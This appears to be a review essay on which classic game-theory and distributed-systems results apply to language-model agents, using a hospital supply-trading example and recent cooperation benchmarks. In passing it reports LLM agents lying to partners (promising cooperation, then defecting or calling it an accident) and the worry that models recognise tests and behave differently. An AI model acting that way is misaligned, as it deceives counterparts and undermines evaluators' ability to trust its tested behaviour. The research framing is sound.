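# Cooperation, noisy communication and trust among AI agents: which classic multi-agent results hold for language-model agents

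## Agents, games, channels and trust: the basic ideas

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs whose results depend on one another's choices. The programs may act for different owners or work on different parts of a task. From the 1980s on, researchers in artificial intelligence, game theory and distributed computing worked out when such programs cooperate, when they can rely on one another's messages, and what they can still achieve over an unreliable channel. Most of these results concern *classical agents*, whose decision rules a programmer has written out or derived from a stated payoff. Many newer systems consist of *LLM agents*, programs in which a large language model (LLM) reads a text history and chooses messages and actions. The older results may not apply to them.

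Suppose two hospitals each use a purchasing agent, and every Monday the two agents trade surplus supplies. Each agent sends the other an order, then decides whether to ship fresh stock or stock so close to its expiry date that its own hospital would otherwise throw it away. The link between them sometimes garbles or loses an order, so a request for 40 boxes of gloves may arrive as a request for 400, or not arrive at all.

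A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Let the payoffs for a single Monday be these, with A's number first in each cell:

| | B ships fresh stock (cooperates) | B ships old stock (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A ships fresh stock (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A ships old stock (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains by shipping old stock whatever B does. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B also ships old stock, and 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't. The same holds for B, so both ship old stock and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. A *social dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. This two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma, and the weekly version is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*.

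The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, though their order matters more than their size. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of LLM agents in social dilemmas, uses 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the repeated game, two rounds of mutual cooperation (3 + 3) must also give an agent a higher total than one round as the cheat and one as the victim (5 + 0), as *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) explains. Otherwise the agents could do better by taking turns cheating each other.

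An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the hospitals trade only once, the only equilibrium is for both to ship old stock. Weekly trade adds others, because this Monday's shipment can affect next Monday's. In one of these, both ship fresh stock until either ships old stock, after which both ship old stock for ever. If further weeks are likely enough, neither agent gains by cheating. But "always ship old stock" remains an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two the agents will play. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, warn against treating an equilibrium as a forecast, because a set of strategies can meet the technical conditions and still be an implausible way for anyone to behave.

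Cooperation can fail even when nobody is tempted to cheat. Suppose a supplier offers the hospitals a discount if both join a bulk order. Each hospital gets 4 if both join, 0 if it joins alone, and 3 if it orders separately, whatever the other does. This is a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperating gives the highest payoff if enough others cooperate, while a safe option gives a lower but certain payoff. Both joining is an equilibrium, and so is both ordering separately. The only obstacle to the better equilibrium is doubt about what the other hospital will do, but that doubt can be enough to prevent it. In the stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find and play the better equilibrium.

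The agents can also talk before they act. A line such as "fresh stock this week, I promise" is *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can still be informative. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company must place an applicant, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job, and only Sally knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she would take it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from what she says. "I will join the bulk order" is like the first case. "I will ship fresh stock" is like the second, at least on a single Monday, because an agent about to ship old stock would gain by making the same promise.

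### Noise, lies and trust

Researchers use the word "noise" for three different faults. In an *action error*, an agent's move differs from the one it intended, as when A's agent chooses fresh stock but the warehouse loads the wrong pallet. In a *misread action*, fresh stock arrives but a faulty scanner at B's end logs it as old. In *message corruption*, the pallets and the records are fine, but an order or a promise gets lost or arrives altered.

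Au and Nau separate action errors from misread actions by their effect on the score. An action error changes the move actually made, and so what both sides earn, whereas a misreading changes only what one side believes. Classic papers on the prisoner's dilemma usually use "noise" to mean action errors. Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), for instance, defines it as random errors in implementing a choice. Coping well with this kind of noise therefore doesn't show that a strategy can handle lost messages. A single action error can on its own set off a long run of reprisals between two agents that play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move).

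LLM agents add a source of action errors, because a program has to extract each move from generated text and can fail. Experimenters handle these failures differently. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an answer that the program still cannot parse after one retry counts as a defection. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the program discards invalid answers and repeats the prompt until it gets a valid one.

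Suppose A's agent promises fresh stock and old stock arrives. Whether the promise was a lie depends on what the agent had chosen to do when it wrote, which B cannot see. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) counts two things as lies: promising to cooperate and then choosing to defect, and passing off a deliberate defection as an accident. The researchers can tell these from honest mistakes because their program flips one move in ten at random and records what the agent chose before the flip. A partner can judge only from the pattern of past conduct.

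Au and Nau retell a story from the First World War in which a salvo hit the British lines during an informal truce. A German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Lying would have been about as easy. In Au and Nau's reading, the British believed him because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

*Trust* is one agent's own estimate of how reliably another will behave. *Reputation* is information about an agent's past conduct that is shared among others. The two can differ: B may have an excellent reputation among the other hospitals in the city, while A's agent expects another bad pallet from B after receiving three in a row. Reputation lets an agent judge a partner it has never dealt with, but it depends on other agents' messages and is only as reliable as those messages.

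A *Byzantine agent* is a group member that may behave in any way, including lying to prevent agreement. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If B confirms A's order over the faulty link and the confirmation gets through, A knows that B received the order. But B does not know that A knows this, so the order is not common knowledge.

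### Where the classic results came from

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the forerunner of today's multi-agent field, assumed that their programs were all on the same side. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and argued that it would not hold in the real world. Their examples were autonomous vehicles from two allied armies with different goals, and automated secretaries that must coordinate their owners' calendars. They added a way of making deals to game theory's payoff matrix. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept. An outcome on every agent's list becomes binding, and if there are several, a fair arbiter picks one.

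These rules remove the prisoner's dilemma. An agent can safely put mutual cooperation on its list because the deal takes effect only if the other agent has listed it too. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved that agents who reason this way about offers, and know this of each other, will cooperate. The proof depends on binding promises, which cheap talk lacks. In an account of his group's early work at Hebrew University, Rosenschein describes the 1985 paper as the first AI research to use game theory to analyse interactions between agents.

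Other results came from neighbouring fields. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. Economists proved that patient players can sustain cooperation in repeated games, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much cheap talk can convey when interests partly conflict. In distributed computing, Leslie Lamport and colleagues studied how many faulty processors a group can tolerate and still agree. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses studied common knowledge among machines that exchange messages. Designers of agent communication languages gave each type of message a fixed meaning to avoid the ambiguity of ordinary speech.

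These traditions make different assumptions about the agents. The economists' theorems assume that players pursue a payoff, while the theorems on faulty processors assume nothing about motives, since a Byzantine processor may do anything.

### How an LLM agent makes a move

We can write down a classical agent's complete decision rule. Au and Nau define a strategy as a function M that takes the history H of past moves and returns a probability of cooperating, M(H), between 0 and 1. For tit-for-tat, M(H) is 1 if there is no history yet or if the partner cooperated last time, and 0 otherwise.

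An LLM agent instead chooses its move by generating text. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment, a program assembles a new prompt for each round. The prompt contains the rules, the four payoffs, a line of character description, the list of past moves and the partner's latest message. It also contains a warning that players sometimes take unintended actions and a stated 70% chance of another round, although every game ran for 30 rounds. It ends with a request to think step by step and then write "ACTION:" followed by one word. The model, Gemma-3-12B, generates a response, and the program extracts the word, sometimes switches it to the opposite move, and adds the result to the history.

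The agent carries only the history of moves from round to round. The history lists moves as executed, so if noise turns an agent's cooperation into a defection, the agent will read in the next round that it chose to defect.

Such an agent can still be described by a function M, because it cooperates with some probability after any given history, but nobody wrote that function, and its input is the whole text. Both the wording of that text and the amount of history in it can change how the agent behaves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that the instructions heavily influence the LLM player's behavior, and the study used the most consistent of several versions tried in a pilot. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds the agents could see in games of up to 500 rounds, with three runs per setting. In the prisoner's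 dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds in view and 20.6% with eighty. Tit-for-tat would not have changed, since it uses only the last move. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, however, cooperation stayed at 95% or above throughout.

For an LLM agent, the payoffs too are just part of the text, whereas for a classical agent the payoff table defines what the agent is trying to achieve. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional agents, which operate on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with LLM agents, whose behaviour comes from pre-trained knowledge refined by prompts, memory and tools. Training may leave a model with a leaning towards honesty or caution, but it does not supply a number for each outcome of the hospitals' trade. Somebody has to describe the payoffs and ask the model to pursue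 them, as Tewolde and colleagues do when they instruct each model to maximise its own points. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* dropped an earlier human study's conversion of points into money, on the grounds that an LLM needs no incentive to play.

This matters because most of the theorems assume that the payoff captures all of the agent's preferences. If a model also tends to be honest regardless of the points, it is in effect playing a different game from the one in the table.

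### Three senses of "carry over"

Saying that a result carries over to LLM agents can mean that the theorem's *assumptions hold* for them, that its *prediction matches* their behaviour, or that the *remedy* derived from it *works*.

An experimenter can make nearly all the assumptions of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model hold. In the model, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The message itself doesn't affect either player's payoff. The receiver does best by matching the number, and the sender does best if the receiver overshoots it by a fixed amount, called the bias. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets up exactly this game for eight LLMs. The only assumption that depends on the prompt is that the sender pursues its payoff.

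The theory predicts that everyone defects in a single-round social dilemma, and most of the language models tested did so. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four such games, and five of the models nearly always defected. The sixth and oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

The same study found that contracts work as a remedy. The agents could propose contracts, vote on them, and sign up to payments that depended on what each player did. The average payoff rose from 0.07 without any remedy to 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation.

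A result can fail in one of these senses and pass in another because a theorem guarantees its conclusion only when its assumptions hold. When they don't, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer proves it. For example, an LLM agent with no payoff of its own may defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma because it worked through the payoff table, or because its training text contained many discussions of the game. The prediction that it defects is correct in both cases, but in the second it may not hold if the game is reworded.

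The cheap-talk experiment used the right game, but the theory's prediction still failed, whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty. Under Crawford and Sobel's analysis, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.26. The language models typically stated the number plus 0.12, so a receiver who knows the bias can recover the number by subtracting it.

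Remedies can also work less well in practice than in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts and under a reputation system that shows agents the records of their partners and of their partners' past partners. Yet the reputation system raised the average only to 0.23. These results are consistent because the theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, not that agents will reach it, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under both arrangements.

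## Three views on whether the older results apply

When LLM agents fail to reach an outcome that is possible according to a theorem, researchers disagree about why. Some think the builders of these systems have ignored results that would have helped them. Others think the theorems describe a different kind of agent. A third group doubts that the experiments so far can settle the question.

### The results apply, and builders ignore them

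*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers on LLM agents have adopted the term "multi-agent system" without the ideas behind it. Its co-authors include Michael Luck and Michael Wooldridge, who wrote a textbook on the older field.

La Malfa and colleagues begin with social behaviour. In the older literature, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents by working out their goals, negotiating and enlisting their help. They grant that LLM agents react and take the initiative, but doubt that these agents are social in this sense, because developers train each model in isolation to answer users' requests. In most systems, a fixed workflow or a central controlling program decides which agent speaks when, so any cooperation comes from the designer. They also cite a survey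 that traced 37% of failures in such systems to poor coordination or misalignment between agents.

They object that designers now build environments around the language model. Earlier designers made few assumptions about which agents would use an environment, whereas most LLM environments consist of text. If hospital A's agent had to trade with a twenty-year-old stock-control program, the program could not take part in a text-only environment. Most of the papers they reviewed also treat the environment as deterministic, although many LLMs give varying answers even with their randomness setting at zero.

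Timing is another gap. B's agent might receive a second order while it is still working on the first. Programmers of concurrent systems have standard remedies, such as storing the new order or telling the sender to wait. Most LLM agents take turns or run in parallel without interacting, so the problem never comes up in testing. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly dealt with agents acting at independent times, while one reading list for the field has more than 1,400 articles.

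The agents also talk in ordinary language, in which "a car is coming" can be information, a warning or an order. La Malfa and colleagues propose using structured languages in the style of KQML, an older agent communication language, for routine messages and free text for cases that no routine covers. They also looked at more than 60 papers that mention "emergent" group behaviour. Only a few defined a way to measure it, and the rest mostly described behaviour that looked striking.

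All this is good evidence that builders are meeting old problems again, but weaker evidence that the old theorems describe LLM agents. Some of it suggests that they don't, because if LLMs misjudge what other agents believe and can't be made to behave predictably, they lack abilities that many older results assume. The evidence on beliefs is disputed. Much of it comes from tests of 2023 models, and La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge later studies that reached more favourable conclusions. They also acknowledge that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI recommend simple, centrally directed designs, and a company that needs a report written may not care whether its agents are social.

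A more modest version of this view, common among people who build such systems, is easier to defend. Many theorems state that some algorithm can achieve a result, not that every group of agents will, so builders can add the algorithm in code outside the model. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) does this by discarding extreme proposals before the LLM agents see them, and *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies related methods to networks where not every agent can reach every other. The added code may still not provide the full guarantee. The classical algorithm also uses a fixed rule to compute each agent's next proposal from the remaining values, but Anand and Pappas leave that step to the model.

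In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde applies the same thinking to incentives. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents can set rules that reward cooperation, even though it can't choose the agents' goals or assume that every owner will instruct an agent to be kind. Tewolde adds that owners may copy or reuse the agents that earn the most. If they do, payoffs will shape the population of agents over time, even if no single agent calculates them.

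Some older results need no assumption about motives at all. Amdahl's law, from the study of parallel computing, limits how much faster a job can go when several workers share it. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, five workers can finish a job that is 90% parallel at most 3.6 times as fast as one worker, and a job that is 20% parallel at most 1.2 times as fast. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with teams of one to five LLM agents on coding jobs of twenty subtasks, running each setting five times. When the subtasks were assigned in advance, the more parallel jobs gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts, and the mostly serial ones gained almost nothing. Teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit on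 the most parallel jobs, which is consistent with the law because it sets only a maximum.

Mieczkowski and colleagues base the comparison on four features that LLM teams share with networks of computers. Each member sees only part of the situation, members exchange messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can fail. The researchers concede that the match is incomplete. Computers on a network follow fixed message formats and usually fail in well-defined ways, but an LLM agent can send a well-formed message that is subtly wrong.

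### LLM agents break the assumptions

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, build on that mismatch. They name three properties of LLM agents that clash with the classic formal languages for describing programs that run side by side:

- **Random output at every endpoint.** The same input can produce a different output each time.
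- **Messages without a fixed type.** A receiver can't rely on getting a message in the expected form, only on getting something close to it most of the time.
- **Gradual drift of meaning.** A message can change its meaning as agents pass it on, with no obvious error at any step.

Randomness is the least damaging of these properties because much of the older theory already includes it. John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium depends on letting players randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Au and Nau's strategies are probabilities of cooperating, and Wu and Axelrod's players make random mistakes. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including choosing at random. Randomness does rule out results that need each program to respond the same way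 every time, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov would reinterpret those as statements about averages.

An LLM's randomness may still differ from the kind in these theoretical models. Theorists usually fix an error rate and treat errors as independent. An LLM's chance of defecting can change with the wording of the prompt, and five agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake.

The lack of message types is a problem for agent communication languages, since a KQML message must specify its type. It is less of a problem for the theory of cheap talk, because a message in Crawford and Sobel's model can be an arbitrary label that gets its meaning from when senders use it and how receivers respond.

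Drift is harder to fit in. Suppose A's agent writes, "We could use 40 boxes by Friday if you can spare them." A relay agent summarises this as "A needs 40 boxes by Friday", and the next one writes "Urgent: A short of 40 boxes". Each message arrived intact and each summary was defensible, but a polite enquiry has become an emergency. Checks that compare the message sent with the message received would find nothing wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that the classic coordination languages have no equivalent of this failure. Their experiment compared five ways of organising agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, as they forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. It didn't measure how often drift happens.

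They keep the older work's ways of specifying who may talk to whom, who decides, when agents must wait for one another, and how a system combines their outputs. Bădică and colleagues also take a middle position, warning against "reinventing the wheel" while stressing how differently LLM agents store knowledge. A classical knowledge base keeps a fact once it is entered, whereas an LLM can use a fact from its prompt during that session, but the fact doesn't change the model. An LLM agent therefore loses track of a partner's cheating unless its prompts keep including a record of it.

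A deeper objection is that payoffs don't determine what these agents do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an LLM agent in a prisoner's dilemma may do what such a character would do, regardless of the payoffs.

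Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested three open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. When asked only to name an action, all three cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, in each of ten runs. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the unbroken cooperation. Steady cooperation in a repeated game can be rational, so it doesn't refute the theory. The dependence on those two words is harder to explain, because a classical agent would ignore them. When asked to reason step by step first, however, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time, so the habit may matter most when an agent answers without reasoning first.

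Assigned roles can have a similar effect. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs created an equilibrium in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody resists. When the prompt described each role's motives, the agents almost never reached that equilibrium, even when shown the full payoff table. When the prompt included the table but not the motives, two Qwen models reached it in 65–90% of cases, while a Llama and a Mistral model still didn't. All four models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One could argue that an activist who campaigns at a loss is pursuing the goal in its description, and so is playing a different game from the one in the table.

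That reply is less convincing when only the size of the payoffs changes. In classical theory, multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change the game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), such scaling substantially changed how much five commercial models cooperated, often in opposite directions.

Training also affects cooperation, but payoffs still matter. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. In one game, each player either keeps a unit or puts it into a shared pool. As each player's return on a contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4, average contributions by the pretrained models fell only from 60% to 57%, while those by the most trained models fell from 42% to 31%.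 Models at different stages behaved differently under the same payoffs, which supports the sceptics. But the extra training made the models more responsive to payoffs, which fits the older theory. The pretrained models may have contributed at nearly the same rate because they hardly took the return into account.

People don't always follow payoffs either. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro et al., 2022) reviews experiments in which people responded to how an action was described, especially when the description raised moral concerns. Theorists have tried to allow for this. *Language-based Games* (2013) lets players care about anything they can put into words, and recovers classical game theory as the case where the words refer only to the players' strategies. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) has each player choose a reasoning prompt.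 These extensions make room for LLM agents, but a theory that lets any wording matter predicts little until someone has measured which wordings affect behavior.

### Present experiments cannot decide it

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help answer the safety question of whether advanced agents with different goals will avoid disastrous failures of cooperation in real use. Simple games are easy to score, but their results are hard to generalise. More realistic games are harder to interpret, because a poor result may reflect weak reasoning rather than unwillingness to cooperate.

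The models also respond to framing details that are irrelevant to the game, and their training data probably includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. They may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Tilli's most worrying case is an agent that cooperates because it isn't competent enough to pursue its own advantage. Researchers could take its cooperation as a sign of safety, and a more capable successor could then defect.

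The last point is somewhat weaker for recent models. Most of those in *CoopEval* defected in single-round dilemmas, so they could evidently see that defecting was to their advantage. But the recognition problem may get worse, since a more capable model should find it easier to spot a textbook game.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report a related criticism of experiments on working teams. If two designs differ in their tools, documents or transcript length, nobody can tell whether one did better because of better coordination or more information. They think this criticism applies to most published comparisons.

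Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into properties of the individual agent. For each property, some research would measure whether an agent has it, and other research would establish how it affects what happens when agents interact. Tilli's example of the second kind is a study in which agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

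The suggested properties fall into five clusters:

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | altruism, spite, how much the agent values later rewards |
| Understanding itself and others | predicting other agents, judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitment | keeping promises at a cost, deception, making credible threats |
| Norms | recognising norms, following them, punishing those who break them |
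| Strategy | pursuing goals consistently, finding equilibria, resisting exploitation |

Tilli separates an agent's ability from its inclination. An agent that can deceive may rarely deceive, so a test of either gives little information about the other. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

The proposal still has the problems it is meant to solve, because a test of promise-keeping is also a prompt, and its wording can affect the answer. Tilli responds that it is easier to study a single property through many different tasks, some of them hard to recognise as tests, than to do the same for a whole social situation. Tilli admits that the results may depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and that an overlooked property could make earlier work obsolete. For that reason, the proposal keeps a role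 for simulated games. Researchers would first predict an outcome from the agents' measured properties, then run the game to check the prediction.

### Where the views part

Defenders and sceptics of the older results often use "carry over" in different senses. Defenders mostly claim that the old remedies work, while sceptics mostly claim that the assumptions behind the results fail. Both claims can be true, because a filter that removes extreme proposals can help a group of agents even if no payoff explains their behaviour.

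The views conflict more sharply over remedies that work by changing an agent's incentives. A contract that penalizes shipping old stock will deter B's agent only if the agent gives weight to the penalty when deciding what to ship. A reputation system will protect A's hospital only if A's agent reads the record and acts on it. Incentives, honesty and trust are therefore harder tests of the older results than lost messages or faulty members.

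Few of these researchers have made a prediction on every disputed point, but their arguments imply the following.

| Disputed point | If the older results apply | If LLM agents break the assumptions | If present experiments can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Agents cooperate more when new rules make cooperation pay | Wording, roles and training matter as much as payoffs | Cooperation in a game says little about cooperation in use |
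| Mistaken moves | Forgiving strategies restore cooperation | Reactions depend on how the prompt describes the mistake | Forgiveness may be a failure to notice or respond to cheating |
| Honesty | Agents mislead when it pays and inform when interests agree | Trained habits of honesty or agreeableness outweigh payoffs | Agents may be honest because they recognise a test |
| Unreliable channels | The old limits hold, and confirmations and resending help | Meaning drifts even when every message arrives | Simple artificial faults don't represent real ones |
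| Faulty members | The old limits hold, and filters help | Honest agents fail to agree even without a saboteur | Results depend on how capable the test's saboteur is |
| Trust | Good records lead agents to reliable partners | Agents may judge a partner correctly and still not act on it | Researchers must test judgement and action separately |
| Ordinary language | Structured messages prevent most misunderstandings | Agents can fill a fixed format with the wrong meaning | Results from one wording may not hold for another |
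| From laboratory to use | Results that depend on the structure of the task carry over | A new model or prompt can overturn a result | Only properties measured across many settings predict behaviour |

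## Do the right incentives produce cooperation?

If cheating this Monday would end the trade in fresh stock, even an agent that cares only about its own payoff may decide not to cheat. The *folk theorem* generalizes this idea to games that the same players repeat with no known end. If another round is always likely enough, the players can sustain, as an equilibrium, any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure with all the others against it.

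The hospitals' payoffs show how likely is enough. Suppose B's agent follows the rule "cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever", and A's agent is deciding whether to cheat. Cheating gains A 5 − 3 = 2 this Monday. On every later Monday both ship old stock, which costs A 3 − 1 = 2 each time. Let δ be the chance, after each Monday, of another one. A can then expect δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) later Mondays, so cheating doesn't pay if

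5 − 3 ≤ (3 − 1) × δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, the punishment would be milder, so the threshold would rise to 2/3. The threat is also believable, because once both hospitals ship old stock, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

The agents can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which Monday will be the last. If both know it is the tenth, both will cheat that day because cheating then has no later consequences. Since they will cheat on the tenth Monday whatever happens on the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate on the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier Monday, so they will cheat from the first.

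The folk theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how likely another round is. We need experiments to find out whether LLM agents end up cooperating or defecting.

### Four ways to change the incentives

The most systematic test so far is *CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts hid the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels. The models played four social dilemmas:

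- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If not, both earn the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the dearer one. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both name 2.
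- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. An investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0, and the partner gets 20.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms to each game. Under *repetition*, the same agents have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. That chance is well above the threshold for these prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which is again 1/2.

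Under *reputation*, agents change partners every round. In the simpler version, each agent sees its new partner's recent games. In the fuller version, it also sees the recent games of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners.

*Mediation* lets an agent hand its decision to a third party, the mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance. Each agent proposes a plan, the agents vote for all the plans they approve of, and each then decides whether to delegate to the mediator under the winning plan. For the hospitals, a good plan would ship fresh stock for both if both delegate, and old stock for a hospital that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If A delegates and B doesn't, the mediator ships old stock for A, which A would have done anyway.

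*Contracts* are the conditional payments described earlier. The agents propose them and vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player accepts it. Suppose a contract makes each hospital pay the other 3 for shipping fresh stock. If B ships fresh stock, A gets 3 by doing the same, because the payments cancel, and 5 − 3 = 2 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 + 3 = 3 by shipping fresh stock and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by shipping fresh stock whatever B does.

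Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If a game has a bad equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, then under each mechanism some equilibrium produces the better outcome, although repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. The proof uses the same kind of threat in each case, where all players do their part in the better outcome but return to the bad equilibrium if anyone deviates.

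An agent that punishes a cheat also defects, so a reputation system has to distinguish punishment from cheating. In the proof, everyone starts with the label "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting against a good partner. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, so punishing a cheat doesn't damage the punisher's label. To work out the labels, an agent must know whom its partner defected against, so the proof uses the fuller records.

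The table shows average payoffs, not rates of cooperation, on the same scale as before, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
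| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Every mechanism raised the overall average. Contracts raised it most, mainly because they were the only mechanism that worked well in the three-player public goods game. In the trust game, repetition alone did better than contracts. Cooperation also depended heavily on meeting the same partner again. When partners changed, the average fell from 0.59 to 0.32, even though agents could see each new partner's record.

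Average payoffs can hide cases where a contract benefits one agent at another's expense. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points per game, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated fully. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

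The last column comes from a simulation of selection. The six models began with equal shares of a population, and over 1,000 steps the models that earned more gained share from those that earned less. With no mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, was driven out and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, almost all of the final population cooperated. Only the mix of models changed, and no model learned anything. The results suggest that if owners copy the agents that earn most, a good mechanism will favour cooperative agents. The simulation left out reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a changing pool of partners rather than a fixed pairing.

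### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The mechanisms' guarantees were less equal in the experiment than in the theorem, because the full theorem for repetition and reputation assumes that agents can see the whole history, and these agents saw only three rounds. For short histories, and for the simpler reputation system, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which agents may threaten punishments they would not want to carry out.

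The incentive to cooperate was still large enough. Cheating in the prisoner's dilemma gained an agent 1 point, but if its partners then defected for only the three rounds in which the cheating stayed visible, it could expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

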